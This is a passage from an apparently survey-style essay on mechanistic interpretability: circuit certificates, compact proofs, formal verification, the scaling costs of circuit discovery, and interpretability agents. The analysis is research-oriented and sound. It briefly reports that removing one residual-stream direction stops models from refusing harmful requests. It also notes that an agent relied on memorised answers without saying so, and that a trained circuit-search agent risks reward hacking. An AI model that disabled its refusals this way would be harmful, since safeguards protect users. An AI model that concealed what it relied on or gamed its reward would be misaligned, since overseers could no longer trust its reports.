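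"At most *k* heads suffice" is an existential claim, so one successful set establishes it. There can be as many as 10²⁶ possible sets, but the certificate only has to correct for the ones the search proposes. Evidence for a set counts only from the moment it is proposed, so the search can use any method to find it. The *j*th set proposed needs extra evidence of log[*j*(*j* + 1)], which is about 4.7 for the tenth. Correcting for all 10²⁶ sets equally would require about 60.

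To certify the claim that no smaller set suffices, a test must rule out every smaller set. In the models where He and colleagues ruled out pairs of heads, there were 56,280 to 165,600 pairs, and ruling them out took about 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Most pairs needed only two interventions, because a pair with a success rate of 90% would fail twice in a row just 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to reject a pair. The test needs no correction for the number of pairs. If the claim is false, at least one pair meets the threshold, and the certificate can be wrong only if the test rejects that pair.

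Both certificates together give an exact circuit size for six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Three Qwen2.5 models all name capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while the smaller and the larger one each need three. For IOI in the 7.6-billion-parameter model, the size is certified only to be between two and seven heads, because that model has too many pairs of heads to test within the budget. Ruling out triples would be much harder still, since the 3-billion-parameter model has about 32 million of them.

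### What a circuit certificate leaves out

The three heads that suffice in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads from the IOI circuit. Swapping their outputs is enough to switch the model's answer from one name to the other, but the three heads couldn't do the task if the rest of the model were ablated. The duplicate token heads and name movers go on working as usual during He and colleagues' swap, so the result doesn't show that the other 23 heads in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit are unnecessary.

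The certificate covers success under this one intervention, on prompts from 12 templates, and doesn't describe what the heads compute. The S-inhibition heads carry both the repeated name and its position, but the two always change together in these prompt pairs, so the certificate would also be consistent with the heads carrying only the name or only the position.

A researcher could come closer to certifying a description by counting a trial as a success only when the network's answer matches a proposed algorithm's prediction. He et al. point out that their certificates need only a series of successes and failures, so they would also work for learned directions. But they would then also certify the carry direction from *Parasite Features*, even though Llama hardly needs that direction for addition. A certificate controls sampling error but doesn't test whether the intervention, prompts and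 success criterion were well chosen.

Circuit size also depends heavily on the threshold. In one GPT-2-sized model, the success rate of the best pair of heads varied between 93.7% and 96.3% during the second half of training. With a 95% threshold, the circuit therefore grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two, while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

In five models, He and colleagues certified with 120 to 200 interventions that removing one direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. The models refused between 65% and 91% of 572 such requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. A response counted as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase. The result is strong evidence that the direction controls refusals of this kind, but it doesn't show what the direction represents or whether the models went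 on to give useful help.

### Using an interpretation to shorten a proof

A proof can cover every possible input, and an interpretation may make such a proof practical to compute. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. According to the interpretation, the head copies the number it attends to, and it attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one.

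Gross and colleagues judge understanding of a model by the length of a proof about its accuracy and the tightness of the bound together. Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs proves its accuracy without any understanding, and proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A good interpretation should make it possible to prove a high accuracy with little computation.

The intermediate proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Roughly, if the model correctly identifies 40 as the largest number when the others are all 5s, and also when they are all 12s, it will be right when they are a mix of 5s and 12s. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs use more of the interpretation, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike.

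| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof has to assume that whatever the interpretation doesn't explain is as harmful as possible, an assumption Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. This prevents errors from canceling out, which can make a circuit look better than it is under mean ablation or resampling. The results also suggest that more accurate interpretations give tighter bounds. Some of the proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on the size of each number. In models where this approximation was more accurate, proofs of the same length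 guaranteed higher accuracy, though the strongest of these trends explained only 41% of the variation.

However, a low bound doesn't necessarily mean that the interpretation is bad, because the bound also depends on the researcher's skill at writing proofs. The trick in the last row of the table separates the average of a quantity from its variation before adding up the worst cases. It relies on the interpretation's finding that some quantities barely vary. A researcher with the same interpretation who hadn't thought of the trick would have reported half the accuracy.

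The main obstacle is noise that has no known structure. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and in the product the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors would combine in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing. Multiplying the matrices out avoids this, but it requires the computation that the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors fail to build up across layers. If so, the problem will be worse in deep networks. As one remedy, they suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about typical cases, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

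*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation of a network, and lists two later papers that use the approach. The approach does apply that generally in principle, but the 2024 experiments support it only for one-layer transformers on a toy task. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs revealed nothing qualitatively new about those models.

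### Circuits that hold throughout a region

Software that verifies neural networks can prove a more limited property of a circuit, which is that it agrees with the full model on every input near a chosen one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that for every input *z* within a distance ε of the chosen input:

‖circuit's output on *z* − model's output on *z*‖ ≤ δ

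To check this, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier then tries to prove that no input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. Verifiers usually use approximate bounds for speed, so a failed proof doesn't always mean the circuit is wrong.

A second version fixes the input and varies the replacement values. The circuit must match the model for every set of values that the ablated components could take across a region of inputs. The guarantee therefore holds whichever of these values the researcher picks, whereas ordinary faithfulness scores can change a lot with that choice.

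Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on image models that are common in verification research. They report that their circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits chosen by sampling, which could break under even tiny changes to the input. A verified circuit has no failures within the chosen region of inputs, but the guarantee doesn't extend beyond it. It is unclear what the right region would be for text, where inputs don't vary continuously as pixel values do. The certificates from He and colleagues cover a whole distribution of prompts, but they allow failures on some of them.

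Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean four different things. The table uses a version of their toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which always equals x₂.

| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
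| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | x₁, x₁ XOR x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | x₂ |

The three-part circuit passes the usual test of removing one part at a time, even though two of its parts cancel each other out and together contribute nothing. Stronger guarantees require more checks, and each check may be slow. For a model with *n* components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of checks that grows with log *n*, while the algorithm for finding a locally minimal one can need a number that grows with *n*². The strongest type of claim is that no smaller set of components suffices, and He and colleagues could verify it only for circuits of two or three heads.

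### Bounds for descriptions of neurons

Guarantees also exist for labels on neurons and features. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, study methods that choose a neuron's label from a fixed list of concepts by measuring which concept best matches its activity on a sample of inputs. They observe that this reverses the usual machine learning problem, because it fits a concept to a neuron instead of fitting a network to a human concept. The standard bounds on how well a fitted model generalises therefore carry over.

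If the match is measured by accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's score on the sample is within *r* of its true value:

r = √[log(2 × number of concepts / δ) / (2 × number of inputs)]

The chosen concept is then at most 2*r* worse than the best one on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, *r* is about 0.023, so the chosen concept is within about 4.6 percentage points of the best.

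Guarantees are much harder to get for rare concepts. Suppose the researcher instead uses AUROC to measure how well the neuron's activity detects the concept. If the concept occurs in one input per 1,000, *r* rises to about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the guarantee useless. Reducing *r* to 0.023 again would take about 10 million inputs. The bound on accuracy stays tight, but accuracy isn't informative for rare concepts. If a neuron is active on 5% of inputs, a concept that never occurs matches it on 95% of inputs. This is a serious limitation for SAE features, most of which are rarely active.

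Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of possible labels instead of one. They resample the inputs 100 times, repeat the labelling each time, and add labels to the set, most frequent first, until it accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On the image model ResNet-50, one labelling method gave fairly stable and concrete labels, while another gave more varied and abstract ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".

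The proof gives a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, but it assumes that the right label is on the list and beats every other label by a clear margin. It also treats the 100 runs as independent, though all of them reuse the same inputs. I would therefore trust the set more as a measure of stability than as a guarantee. The "right" label here is only the one that best matches when the neuron is active, regardless of what the neuron does in the network.

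## How the cost of evaluation grows with model size

Certifying one claim about a circuit can take tens of thousands of interventions. What that costs depends on the model, because every intervention is a run of it. For a whole model, the bill is roughly:

compute = price of one run × (runs to find a circuit + runs to test it) × behaviours × model versions

labour = hours to explain one behaviour × behaviours × model versions

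| Factor | What determines it | Does it grow with parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one run | About two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token | Yes, in proportion |
| Number of parts | Layers, heads, features and sometimes prompt length | Yes, and connections grow with the square of the number of components |
| Interventions per claim | The allowed error and the distance from the threshold | Not for a claim about one fixed set of parts |
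| Behaviours | What people use the model for | Indirectly, because larger models can do more |
| Hours per explanation | The size of the circuit and how familiar its parts are | Unclear |
| Model versions | How often the developer updates the model | No |

As He and colleagues found, a circuit can change during training while accuracy stays the same, so good performance after an update doesn't show that an old explanation still holds. Retesting the explanation takes less work than starting again because the researcher can skip the search.

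### Counting the runs for GPT-2 small

In the usual graph of GPT-2 small, the nodes are the token vectors, the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers and the output. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input has a connection from every node in an earlier layer. For layer *l*, counting from zero, there are 1 + 13*l* such nodes. An MLP layer also reads from the 12 heads in its own layer. That gives:

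- connections into heads: 12 × 3 × Σ(1 + 13*l*) = 36 × 870 = 31,320
- connections into MLP layers: Σ(13 + 13*l*) = 1,014
- connections into the output: 1 + 144 + 12 = 157

There are 32,491 connections in total. Patching each one on 100 prompts takes about 3.2 million runs, or nine hours at 100 runs a second. This is feasible for one behaviour in a tiny model.

The number of connections depends heavily on what researchers treat as a part. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a coarser graph of GPT-2 small with 2,041 connections. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats every token position separately, which gives an average of about 593,000 connections on IOI prompts, and 25.7 million for Llama 3 8B.

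Larger models have more connections to patch, and each run takes more compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, from 2022, has 80 layers of 64 heads. By the counting rule above, it has about 39.7 million connections, roughly 1,200 times as many as GPT-2 small, and each run takes about 560 times as much compute. Patching every connection would therefore take nearly 700,000 times as much compute for prompts of the same length.

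### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. It measures how steeply the logit difference changes as an activation moves away from its clean value, then assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the corrupted value:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean activation

For each pair of prompts, a forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find gradients) gives the slope for every activation at once. Testing 100 pairs therefore takes 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 400 forward passes.

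| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 32,491 | About 39.7 million |
| Relative price of one run | 1 | About 560 |
| Runs to patch every connection on 100 prompts | 3.2 million | 4.0 billion |
| Equivalent runs for attribution patching | 400 | 400 |

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to connections and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its estimates of patching effects were poor. On the Docstring task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were typically about twice as large. A search can succeed with such inaccurate estimates because it only has to rank the important connections near the top. But the hand-found circuits may be wrong, and EAP did poorly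 on InterpBench, where the circuits are known.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is fast enough that memory becomes the main constraint. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) reports about one minute per circuit on GPT-2 medium, with 32 examples and a single GPU. To save memory, the researchers had to process examples one at a time, and they expect memory to be the main obstacle on larger models. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) also found EAP the fastest of the methods it compared, but reports extremely high memory use and less accurate circuits.

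### Where the gradient misleads

The estimate fails when the slope changes between the two activations. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the first word's share is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is the difference between the words' scores. On the clean prompt *s* is 6, so the first word gets 99.8% of the attention. Patching lowers *s* to −2, and the share falls to 11.9%. But the slope at *s* = 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 2 percentage points instead of 88.

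The integrated gradients correction averages the slope at several values between the clean and corrupted ones. In this example, averaging over five evenly spaced values, starting from the clean one, predicts a drop of 78 points, which is much closer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, a version for connections. Two steps were too few to find a faithful circuit for Greater-Than, but any larger number worked about equally well on the three tasks tested. The paper uses five steps, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP.

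This version moves all the activations together. A more careful version moves the activations at one stage of the network at a time while everything before it stays fixed, so the compute it needs grows with the number of layers as well as the number of steps. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used the more careful version with ten steps on SAE features, and found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

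Cancellation is a different problem. Suppose that patching a component directly changes the logit difference by 10 and later layers compensate by −9, so the true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the compensation by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component looks unimportant. Self-repair produces this combination of large opposing effects.

In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) added a correction for each problem. For queries and keys, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for later steps. This takes less than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys combined. To expose cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the estimates. Blocking the layer that compensates reveals the direct effect. Chinchilla would need 80 extra backward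 passes per prompt pair, so the compute for this correction grows with depth, though far more slowly than the compute for patching every connection.

The method can also fail because of the choice of measure. Syed and colleagues point out that it can't use the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs, because that divergence is at its minimum, zero, before any patch, so every gradient there is zero too. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because they use gradients at several points, and only the first point is at the minimum.

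Researchers can catch false positives by actually patching the highest-ranked components. Components that the estimate wrongly ranks low are harder to catch, because nobody checks them again. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be. Even EAP-IG, which finds highly faithful circuits, does not estimate individual patching effects accurately, so the circuits its scores suggest must still be tested with real interventions.

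### The Chinchilla study

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was the first serious attempt to analyse a circuit at this scale. It studied how Chinchilla 70B, after identifying the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, selects the matching letter. The team couldn't use a smaller model from the same family because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 68% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

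Chinchilla has 5,200 heads and MLP layers. Lieberum and colleagues first measured each one's direct effect on the answer, which takes only one ordinary run per prompt for all 5,200. Over 128 prompts, 45 components supplied 80% of the total positive effect, so the researchers then had to patch only those 45. Patching them together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

This shortcut finds the components that directly produce the answer, but it can miss earlier ones that determine what the answer should be. It also can't replace patching, because the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for the difference.

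The researchers had less success working out what the components compute. Some heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. On ordinary questions, three dimensions were enough for each of these heads' queries and keys, and seemed to represent an item's place in a list. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this account explained only part of the heads' behaviour. The tools for locating components now worked on a model several hundred times larger than GPT-2 small, but running the model with less compute would not have shown what the heads were doing.

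### Circuit tracing and human hours

In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* tried to make a model's parts easier to interpret. It trains a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the MLP layers using sparse features, and substitutes it for those layers to create a "replacement model". For a single prompt, researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer.

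The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP layers perfectly, so the graph includes error terms for the difference. These make the graph add up to the original model's output, but nobody can interpret them. A graph can therefore match the output exactly even when much of the influence passes through error terms. The method also takes each head's attention pattern as given, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one word instead of another.

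The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports an average replacement score of 0.53 for two simplified graphs of questions about capital cities. This score is the share of influence from input to output that travels through features instead of error terms. Error terms therefore carried nearly half of the influence, leaving it unexplained, even though researchers chose the task for its simplicity.

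Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. The examples they published were successes. If we assume three hours per prompt and one success in four, each satisfying account takes 12 hours. A thousand of them would take one person about six years of full-time work, and many would cover one prompt rather than a general behaviour. Human labour would cost far more than compute, unless AI agents can take over the reading.

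Researchers can also end up accepting weaker evidence when people have to read the circuit. Marks and colleagues wanted to label every feature in their circuits for matching a verb to its subject. To keep the number manageable, they raised the importance threshold until 86 nodes were left in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B. Both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A 500-node Gemma circuit could explain most of the model's performance, but they would have had to label more than twice as many nodes.

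It is unclear whether circuits get harder to read as models grow. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the circuit's share of all connections fell from 30.9% in Pythia-70M to 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B. But if we count connections the same way as for GPT-2 small, the total grew about 64-fold, so the circuit grew from around 1,100 connections to around 6,500.

*Circuit Condensation* reports a more encouraging result for models given extra training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many candidate connections as GPT-2 small, yet its circuits ended up about the same size. Across all 32 combinations of task and model, model size was not significantly related to the share of connections kept. Because the training was designed to shrink the circuits, these results don't show how large circuits are in ordinary models.

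Published tests of whole circuits in 2026 still tend to use models much smaller than Chinchilla. Arora and colleagues tested circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, and He and colleagues certified sets of heads in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Tests of individual activations have used larger models. Sheshadri and colleagues steered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a rhyme by editing an activation in Claude Opus 4.6, whose size Anthropic hasn't published. Such an edit tests one claim about one layer, so it takes much less work than accounting for everything that leads to an answer.

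### Describing and scoring millions of features

Describing features is much cheaper than tracing circuits because language models automate nearly all of it. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their procedure could describe a million SAE features for $200, which is probably too low. The explainer model reads 40 passages of 32 tokens for each description. At the token prices implied by their scoring estimates, those passages alone would cost over $400 for a million features.

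Scoring the descriptions costs far more. The table scales up their estimates to a million features, with 100 passages per feature.

| Score | Llama 3.1 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

The cheaper version of simulation needs information that providers of the best closed models don't supply. The two scorers gave similar results on detection and fuzzing, so the more expensive one offers little benefit there.

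These prices depend on the number of features and passages, not on the size of the model being described. But finding the passages where each feature is active still requires running that model on enough text, and rare features need a lot of it. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features were never active in 10 million tokens of text cut into 256-token pieces, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With longer pieces, the share that were never active fell to 5%.

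Van der Ben and colleagues found that a new sample of passages can reorder the features, so to get reliable results a careful researcher would repeat the scoring on several samples, multiplying the compute needed. Testing what each feature does to the output would take still more compute, and that compute does grow with model size, because every test requires running the model itself.

### What complexity theory rules out

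None of the search methods above is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. Trying every subset of attention heads would find it, but GPT-2 small has about 2 × 10⁴³ such subsets, and each additional head doubles that number.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers, and showed that finding the smallest circuit that preserves an output is intractable in the worst case, as is finding the smallest set of units whose ablation or patching changes the output. This means that, if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no algorithm can solve every case of either problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't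 always make the problem tractable. Some less demanding problems are tractable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which preserves the output and has at least one part whose removal would change it.

An earlier hardness result doesn't carry over to finding circuits in a transformer. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding minimal sets of neurons that an animal's behaviour depends on belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder still. But the proof works by showing that even simulating such a neural circuit is this hard, and simulating one pass of a transformer is easy.

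Typical cases may also be much easier than the worst case. Worst-case results have to cover networks deliberately wired to encode a difficult puzzle, whereas trained networks may have structure that simple methods can exploit. Hadad and colleagues could not find the smallest circuit by enumeration even on modest graphs, but a faster algorithm often found one nearly as small. A researcher who wants to know how a model completes IOI sentences can usually accept a circuit with a few unnecessary heads.

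Checking a proposed circuit is also easier than finding one. Testing it on one input takes one run, however long the search took. Checking becomes hard when the claim covers all possible inputs or rules out any smaller circuit. A fast search can miss a smaller circuit without any sign that it has done so, so its success on typical models can't support either kind of claim.

### Training models that are easier to check

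Developers could instead reduce the work each explanation requires by training models to be easier to interpret. In the weight-sparse transformers from 2025, for example, each neuron has only a few connections, and circuits for simple tasks are small enough to read. Making the weights sparser reduced capability, although larger models offered a better trade-off between sparsity and capability. But it was difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

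In August 2026, the company Guide Labs claimed that a language model can be made inherently interpretable with little loss of capability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with an extra module between the transformer and its output. The module expresses the transformer's final state as a sum of contributions from over 33,000 named concepts and a remainder for everything else. Each contribution to a logit can therefore be calculated exactly, and removing a concept is a simple edit. Training the model required labels for what the text was about, so the company built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens.

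Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison mixes the effect of the module with differences in data and training method. Better evidence comes from smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the module, at the same compute budgets, over a thousandfold range. They report that the module shifted the exponents of the scaling laws by a small, fixed amount, and conclude that the penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale. The exponents alone can't establish this, because two power laws with different exponents diverge as compute grows. The module does make up a smaller share of larger models, falling from 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B to an estimated share below 1% in the largest models.

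They also found that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and that more of each prediction passed through those concepts. These are the developer's own measures, and most of them cannot be taken on an ordinary model for comparison.

The module lets researchers check with little compute which concepts contributed to an answer. It doesn't show how the transformer below it computes which concepts apply, which is what a circuit is supposed to explain. To learn how Steerling-8B completes an IOI sentence, a researcher would still have to search its 8 billion parameters with the same methods as for any other model.

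## Having AI systems produce and check interpretations

Human labour is the most expensive part of explaining a circuit, so researchers have begun giving the work to AI agents. An interpretability agent is a language model that can run experiments on another model, read the results and decide what to try next. A second language model often scores the agent's explanation.

### How an interpretability agent works

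In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, published in March 2026, Haklay and colleagues describe an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. It starts with 20 prompts and one component of a circuit that people have already found. It can look at where a head attends, patch the component's output from another prompt, or use the logit lens, which shows what words an activation would favour if the model converted it directly into a prediction. The agent then repeats three steps:

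1. Read the latest results.
2. Write several hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Choose experiments to tell the hypotheses apart, often on prompts it has written itself.

For example, the agent tried the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether an IOI head responds specifically to giving. The agent decides when to stop testing, then writes a short description of the component. Claude then groups components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 judges the results by matching each description to one from the published analysis.

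Mistakes in the agent's instructions can lead it to wrong conclusions. The instructions give two explanations for a patch that changes nothing: the component has no influence on the answer, or it holds the same information for both prompts. They omit a third, that backup components may have hidden the effect, as happened in the IOI circuit.

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six published circuits, including a 64-head circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 each time it analyzed a component. Its explanations were fairly close to the published ones, but not consistently closer than those from a one-shot system. In that system, Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its description immediately.

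### Why agreement with published work is weak evidence

This kind of evaluation grades an agent against a published analysis, which may itself be wrong. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit a "previous-token" head, but the agent didn't consistently see that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label could still be right for IOI sentences, which this check didn't use. But a judge given the published answer would mark the agent wrong for describing the head accurately.

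The agent may also have memorised the answer. Claude could list the heads in the IOI circuit by layer and number, along with their roles, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. Claude could also guess an algorithm close to the published one for the box-tracking task.

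To see whether Claude was using the experimental results, the researchers mixed the IOI results with randomly scrambled ones. Performance hardly changed until scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The fall shows that Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. The earlier stability could mean that Claude was filling in the answer from memory or that the real pattern was still visible. If a head gives 80% of its attention to one name, that name keeps at least 32% when 60% of the mixture is scrambled, and a reader comparing several prompts could notice this.

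### Swapping components that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend (QK), then separately the weights that determine what they write (OV), and calculate:

distance = ½ × (√JSD after the QK swap + √JSD after the OV swap)

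JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the predictions before and after the swap. Each head then gets a silhouette score:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*

Here *a* is the head's average distance from the other heads in its group, and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are distinct, and a negative score means the head would fit better in another group.

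| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (average) | One-shot groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups do better than random ones everywhere, so the score detects something real. But it tests only the grouping, so swapping the descriptions of the name movers and the duplicate token heads would leave every number in the table unchanged. Two heads with little effect on the output, such as backups that haven't taken over, could also look interchangeable even if they compute different things. And two heads with the same function in different layers might look different because each takes its input in a different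 form. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

### Good hypotheses, poor tests

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the trouble with answer keys by using 84 networks from InterpBench, whose mechanisms are known. They left out IOI because agents might remember it. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. It then assigns the component to one of five categories, such as "aggregator", and describes what the component and the whole network do.

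| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of the planned tests (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

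(Always choosing the most common category would be right 44% of the time.)

People rated the hypotheses and planned tests for 17 components. Nearly all the hypotheses from the three proprietary models followed from what the agent had observed. The agents did worse at testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code crashed. Other plans tested only part of the claim. For example, in a network that flags spam keywords, one agent proposed that an MLP layer combined information from earlier words, which only attention heads can collect. The experiment it planned didn't test that proposal.

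Skipping the tests lowered the quality of the proprietary models' component descriptions by only 0.01 to 0.07. Most of the score therefore came from plausible first guesses, which were good enough on these small networks. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it ran a causal intervention on only 15 of the networks, and for four others it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A score based on the final answer can't distinguish these cases from real investigations.

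The ranking of the agents also changed on a naturally trained model. For a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, human raters judged that Claude described eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini one. Gemini often treated a component as a cause because the component's output resembled the answer. One circuit is too few to rank the agents, but the benchmark results would not have predicted Gemini's failure.

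### Training an agent to search for circuits

An agent can also learn to find circuits instead of explaining them. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a small network to remove connections from GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first selects 3,000 candidate connections. The agent then removes some, measures how faithful the remaining circuit is, and continues until it decides to stop. Each step is rewarded by the change in:

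value = *w* × (1 − *k*/3,000) − λ × max(0, τ − *f*)

Here *k* is the number of connections left, *f* is faithfulness and τ is the target faithfulness. The weight λ is large, so the agent gains from shrinking the circuit only while faithfulness stays near or above the target.

Any agent trained on a score may learn to raise it without doing what its designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Here, the agent could find circuits that score well on *f* but aren't the model's mechanism. Khadka ran three checks on behaviours that the agent hadn't trained on. Removing the circuit from the full model destroyed the behaviour, random circuits of the same size were unfaithful, and the agent's circuits contained most or all of the components that people had identified in earlier work.

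The first two checks use the same faithfulness measure as the reward, so they would miss any errors that the measure misses. The comparison with earlier work is more independent, but these circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections, and GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers, so a circuit that large may involve most of them. Finding all seven components that earlier work named for gendered pronouns would be stronger evidence if random circuits of the same size usually missed some. Scoring the circuits with a different kind of replacement value would also be a useful check.

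The agent learned something beyond EAP-IG's ranking. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as one built from the same number of EAP-IG's top-ranked connections. But ACDC found smaller circuits than the agent on nine of the ten. Once trained, the agent needs about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, which is fewer than ACDC needs, but training it took roughly 600,000 runs. Khadka therefore claims that circuit search can be learned and reused, but does not claim that this saves compute.

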